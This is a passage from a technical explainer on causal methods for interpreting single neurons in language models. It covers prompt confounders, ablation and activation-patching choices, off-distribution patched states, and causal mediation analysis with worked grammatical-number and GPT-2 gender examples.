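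The natural effect is sometimes the more sensible choice. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion, so it is hard to say what optimism without the emotion would mean. That paper studies how texts affect readers, as does *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020), which models a writer whose chosen property is correlated with other properties of the same text. For grammatical number, the isolated effect is easy to interpret, and it is the effect needed to support a claim about a plural neuron.

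The number of nearby nouns should also vary independently of the subject's number. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) calls the subject's number a causal property, because it determines the verb, and the number of the other nouns a nuisance property, because it should not. If every singular subject appears with *lake* and every plural one with *lakes*, a neuron that tracks the nearest noun's number will look like one that tracks the subject's. Using all four combinations of *author* or *authors* with *lake* or *lakes* tells them apart.

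### Several versions of one treatment

Some properties can be changed in more than one way, and each way can change something else too. To make the subject of "The nurse said that" explicitly male, a researcher could replace *nurse* with *man* or *king*, or replace the whole subject with *he*. *Man* removes the occupation, *king* replaces it with a royal rank, and *he* removes both the occupation and the article, which shortens the prompt. This problem is common in studies of gender, including those that use Vig and colleagues' Professions dataset.

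Causal inference normally assumes that each individual has one potential outcome under each treatment. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that this assumption fails when a treatment has several unrecognised versions, since each may affect the same individual differently. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which may mean breastfeeding for three months or one week, exclusively or with supplements. The question of what a baby would weigh if the mother started breastfeeding has no single answer until someone specifies which version is meant.

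Suppose the neuron's activation rises by 0.2 when *nurse* is replaced with *man*, by 1.5 with *king* and by 0.1 with *he*. The average of 0.6 is far from all three values, and it drops to 0.15 without *king*. This neuron probably has more to do with royalty than with gender, but readers can see this only if the researcher reports each replacement separately. The researcher can also narrow the treatment to a single replacement, such as *nurse* with *man*, and narrow the claim to match. Grammatical number in English causes fewer problems because most nouns have only one plural, but a plural subject can still take different forms, such as "the authors", "several authors" and "the author and the editor".

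### Wilam's calibrated profiles

A template fixes many details that nobody meant to study, while a corpus sample leaves them uncontrolled. Wilam's paper, a single-author preprint from November 2026, tries something in between. Wilam generates the prompts automatically, draws each detail at the rate at which it occurs in real text, and logs every draw. The method was built for Python code, where the property is a construct such as a *for* loop, and Wilam applied it to the 147,456 MLP hidden units of OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for code. It works as follows:

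1. List the details that surround a construct, such as variable names, nesting, length and neighbouring constructs, and measure how common each is in 253,398 public Python files.
2. Generate set A, 720 prompts with the construct in its role. For *for*, each prompt contains a loop.
3. Generate set B, 720 prompts with the same token out of that role. Here *for* appears in a comment, a string or a name, or does a different grammatical job.
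4. Generate set C, ordinary code that has nothing to do with any particular construct. Use it to find each neuron's mean activation μ and spread σ (its standard deviation) at each of 20 kinds of position.
5. Record every neuron at the construct's first token in A and B, and calculate its response:

> response = average over A of (activation − μ)/σ − average over B of (activation − μ)/σ

6. Draw sets A and B a second time, with new surroundings, and see how much the responses change.

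Averaging over A reduces the influence of any single prompt. Subtracting B removes the effect of the token *for* itself, and dividing by σ puts all neurons on one scale. The design seems to separate a word's role from the word itself. Wilam compared the 5% of neurons that responded most to *for* in loops with the 5% that responded most to it in comprehensions, a compact way to build lists, and the two groups shared only about a quarter of their neurons.

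Before interpreting any neuron, Wilam requires at least 80% of a construct's prompts to have the same token at the point of reading, and 19 of 188 constructs failed. It then runs nine more checks, two of which can stop the analysis. One shuffles the A and B labels, and the other compares two halves of the same set. Neither should produce a response close to the real one. In the 31 constructs tested, the real response was typically more than 10 times the 95th percentile of the responses from these two checks.

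The remaining seven checks limit what a researcher may conclude, and cover agreement between the two draws, the number of prompts, prompt length, the mix of surroundings, the margins of error, the neighbouring constructs, and the smallest spread allowed for σ. The two draws gave nearly identical profiles, and 56 of the 720 prompts were typically enough. But the draws shared the same eight basic shapes for each construct, so their agreement is little evidence of how other shapes would behave, and Wilam calculates margins of error by resampling the shapes instead.

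Changing the mix of surroundings, however, typically moved the profile more than twice as far as a new draw did. In eight kinds of statement, including *for* loops, sets A and B also differed in how often they contained certain neighbouring constructs. The largest gap for each kind was between 19 and 68 percentage points, above the planned maximum of 15. Some of the apparent loop neurons may therefore respond to code that tends to appear near loops. An advantage of the method is that it reveals this problem, which most template studies would not.

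To apply the method to natural language, a researcher would need a fixed list of linguistic properties, a tagger for them in place of a Python parser, a reference corpus, and new choices about where to read and which positions to treat as alike. Set B would also need a new definition for every word. This is manageable for *that*, which can introduce a clause or point to a noun, but awkward for plurals, because *authors* is plural almost everywhere it appears. A researcher could use the word as a name for itself, as in "*Authors* has seven letters", or compare "these sheep" with "this sheep", using nouns whose form doesn't change. For most nouns, set B would have to contain the singulars, so the token would change along with the number.

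### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher puts the singular and plural forms of 200 nouns into "The … near the lake" and records the activation of one MLP hidden unit at *lake*. The unit's mean activation is 1.9 with plural subjects and 0.4 with singular ones. At similar positions in ordinary text, its activation has a spread of 0.5.

> effect = 1.9 − 0.4 = 1.5
>
> effect in spreads = 1.5 / 0.5 = 3

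A difference of 1.5 is large for a neuron with a spread of 0.5, because it equals three spreads. For a neuron with a spread of 10, the same difference would be only 0.15 spreads and would hardly stand out from normal variation. The spread measures how much the neuron normally varies, not how precise the estimate is.

If the prompts have dealt with the confounders, this result supports the link from the property to the neuron, but not the link from the neuron to the verb. Wilam tested the second link by setting the 5% of neurons with the largest responses to zero. For 14 of 16 constructs, this increased the fully pretrained model's prediction errors more than removing random neurons did. But the test removed 7,373 neurons at a time, so we cannot infer from it what any one of them does.

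## Changing a neuron's activation

A researcher can test whether a neuron affects the verb by running the model on a prompt, replacing the neuron's activation at one token position, and letting the model compute the rest as usual. Any change in the output is the effect of the replacement. Wilam replaced activations with zero, but researchers can use several other values, and the same neuron can look important with one value and irrelevant with another.

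Take an invented neuron, a residual-stream coordinate recorded at *lake* in "The author near the lake", "The authors near the lake" and 199 similar pairs. Its activation always lies between 2 and 4. With singular subjects it ranges from 2.0 to 2.8 and averages 2.4, and with plural subjects it ranges from 3.2 to 4.0 and averages 3.6. Each unit of activation raises the preference for *are*, log P(*are*) − log P(*is*), by 0.5. On a plural prompt where the activation is 3.6, the usual interventions give very different results:

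| Intervention | New activation | Change in the preference for *are* |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | −1.8 |
| Set to the mean over all prompts | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| Copy from a random prompt | about 2.4 or 3.6 | about −0.6 or 0 |
| Copy from the paired singular prompt | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Double | 7.2 | +1.8 |
| Add 1.2 | 4.8 | +0.6 |

### Removing the signal

Setting a neuron to zero measures how much the output depends on its whole activation. Most of the −1.8 in the table is unrelated to number, because the neuron adds 1.2 to the preference for *are* even when the subject is singular. A neuron with an activation of 3 on every prompt would carry no information about number, but setting it to zero would still lower the preference by 1.5.

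Zero is also far outside this neuron's normal range. It lies 2 below the lowest activation that any text produces, a distance as wide as the range itself. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally don't consider zero a principled choice unless it is the unit's default value. Zero may be the default for an MLP hidden unit that is off on most text, but it has no special status for a residual-stream coordinate. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that when models were cut down to the components needed for one task, more components had to be kept if the others were set to zero instead of their mean. The paper's explanation is that all components share the residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can disturb relevant ones in later layers.

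Setting the neuron to its mean keeps the constant part of the activation and removes only the variation between prompts. In the example, the mean is 3.0, which is inside the normal range. No prompt produces that value, however, because singular activations stop at 2.8 and plural ones start at 3.2. The result depends on which prompts the researcher averages over. The mean over plural prompts is 3.6, and using it on plural prompts would change nothing on average. The mean over all prompts lowers the preference for *are* by 0.3 on plural prompts and raises it by 0.3 on singular ones, so the two effects cancel unless the researcher reports them separately.

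*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the term resample ablation for copying the neuron's activation from a random prompt. This always gives the neuron a value that some text produces, and it tests whether the output depends on the neuron having the right activation for this prompt. But half the random prompts in the example also have plural subjects, so the average effect is half that of setting the neuron to its value for singular subjects. If the neuron also tracks topic, the random activation carries the wrong topic too, so the result no longer reflects number alone.

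### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson separate two ways in which a replacement can harm the model's predictions. Deletion removes information that the original activation carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the prompt like a different one, or in a way it never treated any training text. To measure how important a component is, they want to count deletion and leave out as much spoofing as possible. They therefore replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

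> a* = the constant that minimises the average gap between the changed model's predictions and the original model's predictions

Zero and the mean are constants too, so neither can do less damage than a*. A random activation can't do less damage on average either, because each value it could take is a constant that does at least as much damage as a*. Since none of these values depends on the prompt, they all delete the same information. Any damage beyond that of a* must come from spoofing.

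Li and Janson measured this extra damage in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with *John*. They replaced the outputs of MLP blocks and attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block). For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as replacing the output with zero, 18% as much as using the output from a random prompt, and 33% as much as using the mean output. Most of the damage that the older methods measured was therefore an artefact of the replacement value. These percentages may not apply to single neurons, because the output of a head or block consists of many numbers, which leaves more room for unnatural combinations than the activation of one neuron.

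For a single neuron, optimal ablation needs only one number, which a researcher could find by trying a grid of values. In the example, this number would be about 3.0, the same as the mean. However, the definition doesn't restrict the number to the neuron's normal range. Optimal ablation also measures only how important a neuron is. It doesn't show whether the neuron is important because it carries, for example, the topic, the tense or the position in the sentence.

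Later work has not settled on optimal ablation as the standard. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared replacement values in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate important parts of a model. They used each value to find a circuit, the set of connections that performs a task. On the names task in GPT-2, circuits found with paired inputs had an error of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for the mean and 0.30 for optimal ablation. In Qwen-2.5, a newer model, the errors were nearly equal (0.15, 0.18 and 0.16).

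This comparison favours paired inputs, because the benchmark also used paired inputs to score the circuits, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested a network trained to contain a known circuit, where the score did not depend on the replacement value. There, mean ablation (0.78) and optimal ablation (0.77) scored slightly higher than paired inputs (0.73), on a scale where 1 is perfect. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that paired inputs find the true mechanism more reliably. The better reason to use them is that they let the researcher choose which property to test.

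### Copying the activation from the paired input

An interchange intervention takes two prompts and three runs, a design that *PatchLens* (2026) still presents as standard. A researcher who wants to test the plural neuron would:

1. Run the model on "The authors near the lake" and save the neuron's activation at *lake*.
2. Run it on "The author near the lake" and record the preference for *are*.
3. Run it on "The author near the lake" again, with the saved activation in place of the neuron's own, and record the new preference.

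This measures the indirect effect, which is how much of the verb's dependence on number goes through the neuron at that position. The next section defines it precisely. An activation that is the same in both prompts does not affect the result.

The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while copying from an Italian translation locates those that process the language. Neither pair reveals components that respond the same way to both prompts. For the same reason, *author* and *authors* will not reveal a neuron that is necessary for producing any verb, singular or plural. The method is therefore good for testing a claim about number but not for finding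 everything involved in agreement.

The main danger is that an interchange copies every difference between the two prompts, so any confounder in the pair also confounds the result. Li and Janson also object that good pairs take human ingenuity to write, and that the copied activation still depends on the original prompt and may contain information about it. That dependence is a problem when the goal is to delete everything the neuron carries, but it is useful when testing grammatical number, because the topic and the rest of the sentence should stay the same. Li and Janson also count giving the neuron a singular value in a plural run as spoofing, but this is the intervention needed to test a claim about number.

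Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of writing pairs of prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with substituting similar words. When they restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the strongest effect was two to five times larger with noise than with substituted words. On the names task, the correct name normally receives 0.58 of the attention of the heads that copy the answer. With noise, these heads divided their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), which suggests that the noise disrupted their normal operation as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda recommend substituting words whenever possible.

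### Supplying a value and removing one

As with the "either" and "both" models, copying the plural activation into the singular run tests sufficiency, and doing the reverse tests necessity. In the invented example, the two interchanges have equal and opposite effects because each unit of activation raises the preference for *are* by the same amount. Real models are less regular, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not symmetric.

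They illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with *Prize*. An attention head in the first layer copies information about *Nobel* to the position of *Peace*, and a neuron in the second layer combines the two words and raises the probability of *Prize*. Replacing the activation of either the head or the neuron with its activation from a run on random words prevents this completion. Copying the neuron's normal activation into a run on random words restores *Prize*, but copying only the head's output does not, because *Peace* is still missing.

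Setting a neuron's activation directly bypasses the computation that normally produces it. A neuron in a late layer may therefore pass this test because it relays a result that dozens of earlier neurons computed, even though each of those neurons fails the test on its own.

The effect also depends on the replacement value. Setting the neuron to its mean in a plural run removes the plural value without supplying the singular one, and in the example this changes the verb preference half as much as an interchange does. Removal can also understate the neuron's effect because other neurons compensate.

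### Scaling and adding

Multiplying an activation or adding a constant to it tests whether the neuron can steer the output, but it is easy to overestimate how well this shows that the model normally uses the neuron. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. That would raise the invented neuron's activation from 3.6 to 54, and a change that large in almost any neuron could change the verb.

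Scaling also changes activations relative to zero, so it barely moves one near zero and makes a negative one more negative. Adding a constant avoids this. A sensible constant is the average difference in activation between plural and singular subjects, here 1.2. Adding it on singular prompts shifts the range from 2.0–2.8 to 3.2–4.0, which is the plural range, but adding it on plural prompts pushes the neuron above its normal range. A verb preference that rises steadily as the researcher moves the activation through its normal range is better evidence than one large jump in preference when the activation is outside that range.

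### Choosing the token position

The researcher also has to choose the word at which to intervene. Copying the activation at the first word, *The*, changes nothing in a left-to-right model, because both prompts are identical up to that point. An intervention at *author* tests whether later words receive number information from the neuron at the subject, while one at *lake* tests whether the neuron carries that information where the model predicts the verb.

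The effect of changing a neuron can depend on the token position where the change is made. Lasri and colleagues found that erasing grammatical number at the subject noun in BERT affected the verb only up to layer 8. Changing a layer 10 neuron at the subject could therefore show no effect even if the same neuron matters elsewhere in the sentence. Changing it at every position at once would detect the effect but not show where it arose.

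Testing every neuron separately at every token position takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP hidden units, so a five-token prompt would require 184,320 interventions. Heimersheim and Nanda advise intervening first on the whole residual-stream vector at each layer and position, then on smaller components where that has an effect. For most of its tasks, *MIB* tries only a few hand-picked positions and selects the highest-scoring one at each layer. The highest of several scores is partly due to luck, so a researcher who chooses a position this way should measure its effect again on new prompts.

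Activations should be copied between tokens that play the same role in the two prompts, even if their positions differ. If the tokenizer splits a plural noun in the source prompt into two tokens, every later token shifts by one, and copying from the fifth token to the fifth would give the neuron at *lake* an activation from *the*.

The result also depends on which word is changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the repeated name in the names task, they missed most of the heads that copy the answer. When they changed the first mention and the other name instead, they found all three with nearly every method. The output measure also matters. In their factual prompts, the last word of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of the middle words when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured a difference in log-probabilities. A claim that a neuron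 acts at one word should therefore hold for more than one measure.

### States that no text produces

Zhang and Nanda prefer word replacement partly because ordinary prompts produce normal activations. This is true of each unpatched run, but the patched run combines activations from two prompts, so the neuron's new value may be normal by itself and still never occur alongside its neighbours' values in an unpatched run.

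Suppose the invented neuron has a neighbour whose activation is always within 0.2 of its own. A hidden unit in a later layer subtracts the neuron's activation from the neighbour's, subtracts another 1, and outputs zero if the result is negative. On ordinary text it always outputs zero. On a plural prompt, where both neurons are at 3.6, changing only the first one gives:

| New activation | Calculation | Later unit's output |
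|---|---|---|
| Paired singular value, 2.4 | 3.6 − 2.4 − 1 | 0.2 |
| Mean, 3.0 | 3.6 − 3.0 − 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 3.6 − 0 − 1 | 2.6 |

If the later unit raises the probability of *is*, the first and last interventions overstate the neuron's role in choosing the verb, because part of their effect passes through a path that the model never uses on real text. Setting the activation to zero causes by far the largest error in this example, but an interchange can also cause error.

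Grant and colleagues prove that this kind of mismatch is hard to avoid. In their simplest case, the normal values of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. One input puts the pair at the right-hand edge, (r, 0), and another puts it at the top, (0, r). Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second input gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41r from the centre. The only shapes that avoid this are boxes aligned with the neurons' axes, where any normal value of one neuron can occur with any normal value of the other. For every other shape, enough swaps will produce a combination that doesn't occur naturally.

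They also measured how far three common methods move activations from their natural distribution: adding an average difference, swapping learned directions, and replacing activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds them from learned features. All three shifts were larger than the ordinary variation between samples. None of these tests used single neurons, but the proof covers them.

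Unnatural states can be common without usually spoiling the conclusion. Grant and colleagues point out that a deviation is harmless to most claims if it does not affect later layers, but harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, like the later unit in the example. They built a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes flipped the answer through a unit that was inactive on every natural input. They also showed that an intervention can change the output in some contexts and not in others, so seeing no change on a few prompts does not rule out a problem. But they constructed these harmful cases and did not estimate how often such pathways distort results in real language models. The best evidence that the problem matters in practice is still the excess damage that Li and Janson measured for zero, mean and random replacements.

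### Proposed repairs

Grant and colleagues propose a penalty for methods that learn which directions to swap. It compares each patched vector with the average of natural vectors that have the intended properties, and favours directions that keep the two close. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the mismatch without making the swaps less accurate. In small synthetic networks, directions trained this way also transferred better to a related task. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller mismatch does not rule out active hidden pathways. Because the penalty works by adjusting learned directions, it does not apply when the researcher has already chosen a particular neuron to change.

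Their simpler suggestions are more useful for single neurons. A researcher can report how far the patched state lies from natural ones, repeat the intervention in varied contexts, and check whether it activates later units that are inactive on natural inputs. The last check would detect the extra unit in the example. They also suggest moving the patched vector back to the region that natural activations occupy, but this changes neighbouring neurons too, so the experiment no longer tests the neuron alone.

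Coherent counterfactual ablation, the method in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, changes the input instead of overwriting the neuron's activation. At each step it calculates how the activation depends on the input, makes the smallest input change that lowers the activation, and runs the unchanged network on the new input. It continues until the activation reaches zero or no suitable step remains. The network can produce every state along the way by itself. In the example, the neighbour's activation would fall together with the neuron's, and the later unit would stay inactive.

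Besides being unable to isolate one neuron, this approach has the drawback that the smallest change that lowers a plural neuron's activation may make the subject singular. The experiment would then measure the effect of number through every path in the model, not just through that neuron. Something similar happened in the paper's tests on hand-built networks that sort points into four quadrants. The links between neurons that appeared early in an ablation followed the designed computation, while later ones reflected inputs moving towards a neighbouring quadrant.

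These networks had two input numbers and at most eight hidden neurons, so the method is far from usable on a language model. It would also be harder to apply to text than to points in a plane, because changing *authors* gradually into *author* would pass through input vectors that correspond to no word. The network could compute a state for each of these vectors, but no text would produce most of those states.

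## Measuring how much of the effect passes through a neuron

Giving a neuron its plural activation on a singular prompt might raise the preference for *are* by 1.0. If a plural subject raises that preference by 1.2, most of the effect of number seems to go through the neuron, but if a plural subject raises it by 40, hardly any does. Causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed for studies of people, makes this comparison. It divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that takes other routes. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to the neurons of GPT-2.

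### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin. If the manufacturer found a way to remove the headaches, patients would take less aspirin, and the manufacturer would want to know how much of the drug's benefit would remain.

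Suppose these are the recovery rates:

| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 30% | 40% |
| Drug | 50% | 80% |

Suppose also that 10% of patients take aspirin if they don't get the drug and 60% do if they get it, and that aspirin takers are otherwise like everyone else. Then 31% recover without the drug and 68% with it. The analysis compares three quantities:

- The total effect is 68 − 31 = 37 percentage points.
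- The natural direct effect is the gain if everyone gets the drug but takes only the aspirin they would have taken without it. In that case 53% recover, a gain of 22 points.
- The natural indirect effect is the gain if nobody gets the drug but everyone takes the aspirin they would have taken with it. In that case 36% recover, a gain of 5 points.

These effects are "natural" because each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have chosen in one of the two situations. A controlled direct effect is the effect when everyone takes the same amount. In this example, it is 20 points if nobody takes aspirin and 40 if everybody does. Pearl recommends the controlled version for deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment, and the natural version for the manufacturer's question. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding a variable constant cannot block the direct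 path.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 27 points, 10 less than the total effect. Aspirin adds 10 points for patients without the drug and 30 for patients with it, but the natural indirect effect includes only the 10-point gain. The drug makes an extra 50% of patients take aspirin, so the sum leaves out 50% of the 20-point difference, which is 10 points.

### The four runs

For a neuron, the subject's number takes the place of the drug, the neuron's activation takes the place of the aspirin, and the model's preference for *are* takes the place of recovery. M(singular) and M(plural) are the activations that the neuron has with each subject, and Y(subject, activation) is the score log P(*are*) − log P(*is*) when the prompt has that subject and the neuron has that activation. In the version that Vig and colleagues use, apart from the scale of the score, the three effects on one prompt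 are:

> total effect = Y(plural, M(plural)) − Y(singular, M(singular))
>
> natural direct effect = Y(plural, M(singular)) − Y(singular, M(singular))
>
> natural indirect effect = Y(singular, M(plural)) − Y(singular, M(singular))

The estimands are the averages of these quantities over the prompts. Computing them takes two ordinary runs and two interchange interventions. In an invented example, the four runs give these scores:

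| Prompt | Neuron's activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | its own | −2.0 |
| Plural | its own | +2.0 |
| Singular | plural value | −1.0 |
| Plural | singular value | +1.6 |

The total effect is 4.0. Supplying the plural value on the singular prompt raises the score by 1.0, so a quarter of the effect seems to pass through the neuron. But removing the plural value on the plural prompt lowers the score by only 0.4, which suggests that a tenth does.

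Both numbers are legitimate indirect effects. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland distinguished them in 1992, and *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* sets out the full scheme. The 1.0 is the *pure* indirect effect, which a researcher measures with the subject in its original state. The 0.4 is the *total* indirect effect, which they measure with the subject already changed. Direct effects also come in two versions, depending on which activation the neuron keeps while the subject changes:

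| | Pure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1.6 − (−2.0) = 3.6 | 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0 |
| Indirect effect | −1.0 − (−2.0) = 1.0 | 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4 |

The total effect always equals the pure direct effect plus the total indirect effect (here 3.6 + 0.4 = 4.0), and also the total direct effect plus the pure indirect effect (3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0). The two pure effects need not sum to the total effect, and here they sum to 4.6. Pearl proves an equivalent rule, that the total effect equals the pure indirect effect minus the pure direct effect of the reverse change. With the neuron kept at its plural value, changing the subject from plural to singular moves the score from 2.0 to −1.0, so the rule gives 1.0 − (−3.0) = 4.0. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the pure and total versions of each effect are equal.

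The two are easy to confuse because the term "natural" is used inconsistently. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl renamed the pure direct effect "natural". His natural indirect effect is also the pure one, and Vig and colleagues follow his usage. But *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, a medical study, uses "natural indirect effect" for the total version, which is the sum of the pure indirect effect and a "mediated interaction". This interaction accounts for the 10 missing points in the aspirin example. In the neuron example it is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6.

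### Paths that back each other up and paths that need each other

The "either" and "both" models from earlier show what the difference between 1.0 and 0.4 can mean. The "either" model is a logical OR, since neuron A or neuron B is enough to produce *are*, and the "both" model is a logical AND. If A is the mediator and the score is 1 for *are* and 0 for *is*, the total effect is 1 in both models, but the parts differ:

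| | Pure indirect effect | Total indirect effect | Pure direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Either" model (OR) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Both" model (AND) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The pure indirect effect tests whether A is sufficient, and the total indirect effect tests whether it is necessary. A researcher who measured only the pure indirect effect would attribute the whole effect to A in the OR model and none of it to A in the AND model.

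Pearl describes a patient who fits the AND case. The patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and the pure indirect effect is zero because aspirin does nothing without the drug. The patient still recovers when treated, so a treatment can have an effect even when both of these quantities are zero.

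In the invented example, the pure effect is larger than the total effect. This is a milder form of the OR pattern, in which other neurons partly make up for the loss of this one. If the total effect were larger, the neuron would depend on other signals that only a plural subject provides. Doing both interchanges takes only one more run than doing either alone, so there is little reason to report just one.

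Published studies differ in which version they use. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) note in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* that they measure the total natural indirect effect, while Vig and colleagues measured the pure one. The same neuron could therefore have an effect of 0.4 in one paper and 1.0 in another, which a reader might mistake for a difference between models.

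### What medicine has to assume

*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* lists four conditions that natural effects have to meet. In the aspirin example, they are:

- Nothing unmeasured affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.
- Nothing unmeasured affects both who takes aspirin and who recovers.
- Nothing unmeasured affects both who gets the drug and who takes aspirin.
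- Nothing that the drug itself changes affects both aspirin use and recovery.

Assigning the drug by coin toss satisfies the conditions about who gets it, but doesn't control who takes aspirin. If sicker patients get worse headaches, they will take more aspirin and recover less often, so the aspirin will look harmful. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) proves that the data contain no information about whether it is credible to assume that this isn't happening. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) cites Robins and Richardson for the point that no experiment can enforce the required condition on the mediator (here, the aspirin), even by randomising it.

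The natural indirect effect is difficult to measure because it depends on how an untreated patient would do with the amount of aspirin they would have taken if treated. Doctors can only learn that amount by treating the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with pointing out that the same people would have to go through the experiment twice.

The last condition often fails. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation* examines how much CPR by bystanders protects the brain other than by restarting circulation. The patient's heart rhythm may affect both circulation and the brain, but medical staff record it after the compressions have begun, so the compressions may already have changed it. The study therefore treats its rhythm-adjusted results as a conservative lower bound. More generally, researchers calculate how strong a hidden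 confounder would have to be to overturn the result. According to *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026), this requires values for how strongly the confounder is linked to the mediator and how strongly it affects the outcome, neither of which can be learned from the data.

### What running the network twice removes

With a language model, one run on the plural prompt gives the neuron's activation, M(plural). A second run on the singular prompt, with the neuron set to that activation, gives the score. Doctors can never observe the equivalent quantity for a patient.

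Setting the neuron's activation also removes confounding, even by variables that the treatment changes. Neurons in earlier layers that respond to the subject's number would violate the last of the four conditions in a study based on recorded activations, but in the patched run they all keep their singular activations. Each run is separate, so one prompt's treatment cannot affect another prompt's outcome.

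A reviewer of Vig and colleagues' NeurIPS paper complained that it did not state any of these assumptions, and suggested that residual connections might violate them. These connections carry information past a block, so the subject's number can reach the output without going through the neuron. That would bias an estimate based on recorded activations, but in an interchange intervention it only adds to the direct effect, as it should. The reviewer was still right that the paper should have stated its assumptions, because some of them matter for a network. The edit must have a single well-defined version and change only the intended property, and the patched run must not activate routes that the model never uses on real text.

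Pearl also defines effects along a single path. A neuron's indirect effect covers every path from the neuron to the verb, but a researcher may want only the part that goes through, for example, one attention head in a later layer. Pearl shows that in studies of people, some path-specific effects cannot be estimated from data even when every confounder is observed. In a network, the researcher can measure the effect through that head by giving it the neuron's changed activation and giving everything else the original activation.

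### Gender in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues studied prompts such as "The nurse said that". They combined 17 templates with 169 professions, each a single token, to make 2,873 prompts. For each prompt they measured the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. They then replaced the profession with *man* if its stereotype is female and *woman* if it is male, and expressed each effect as a proportional change in the ratio. For the nurse prompt, the calculation is:

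> ratio with *nurse* = P(*he*) / P(*she*) = 0.03 / 0.22 ≈ 0.14
>
> ratio with *man* ≈ 13.1
>
> total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

With *man*, the two probabilities are about 0.32 and 0.02. Their ratio is 13.1, although dividing these rounded figures gives 16.

On average, the total effect was 112 for GPT-2 small and 225 for GPT-2 XL, the largest version. A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights scored 0.1, so almost all of the effect comes from training. Much of this effect, which the paper calls gender bias, reflects the ordinary meaning of *man*. A model that gave *he* and *she* equal probability after *nurse* would still have a total effect of 12.1 if *he* were 13.1 times as likely as *she* after *man*. The results are therefore better evidence about how GPT-2 processes the gender of a noun than about whether it is biased.

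Vig and colleagues treated each residual-stream coordinate at the profession word as a neuron. They gave each neuron the activation it has on the edited prompt and measured the pure indirect effect. The effects were strongest in the word embeddings (the input vectors) and the first layer. Changing 4% of the neurons together was enough to match the effect of changing all of them.

The design guarantees part of this result. The two prompts differ in one word, so copying all 768 embedding coordinates of *man* into the place of *nurse* turns one prompt into the other and must produce the total effect, whatever the model does afterwards. These coordinates make up only 7.7% of the 9,984 neurons in GPT-2 small, so the finding that 4% of the neurons can match the total effect is less surprising than it sounds. The low effects in later layers are also partly due to the choice of token position. By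 those layers, attention blocks may already have copied the noun's gender to later words, and a change at *nurse* comes too late to alter what was copied.

However, some of the concentration seems to be real. Vig and colleagues also replaced the professions with *person* and measured the probability of *they*. The same guarantee applies to this edit, but the effects were spread over all layers. Of the 100 neurons with the largest effects in GPT-2 small, only about 30 were in the embeddings and first layer.

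Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads added up to roughly the total effect, which they considered surprising in a nonlinear model. They measured this on a different set of sentences from the profession prompts, and the total effect in GPT-2 small was only 0.25. Almost any smooth function is roughly linear over such a small change, so the result gives little reason to expect the same for neurons on the profession prompts, where the effects are hundreds of times larger. A reviewer asked about the direct effects of neurons, but the main text does not report any.

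### How the output measure changes the answer

A single neuron can look far less important on a ratio scale than on a log scale. In the earlier example, the score is the logarithm of P(*are*) / P(*is*). Using the ratio itself for the same experiment gives a total effect of 53.6 and a pure indirect effect of 1.7, so the neuron's share drops from 25% to 3%.

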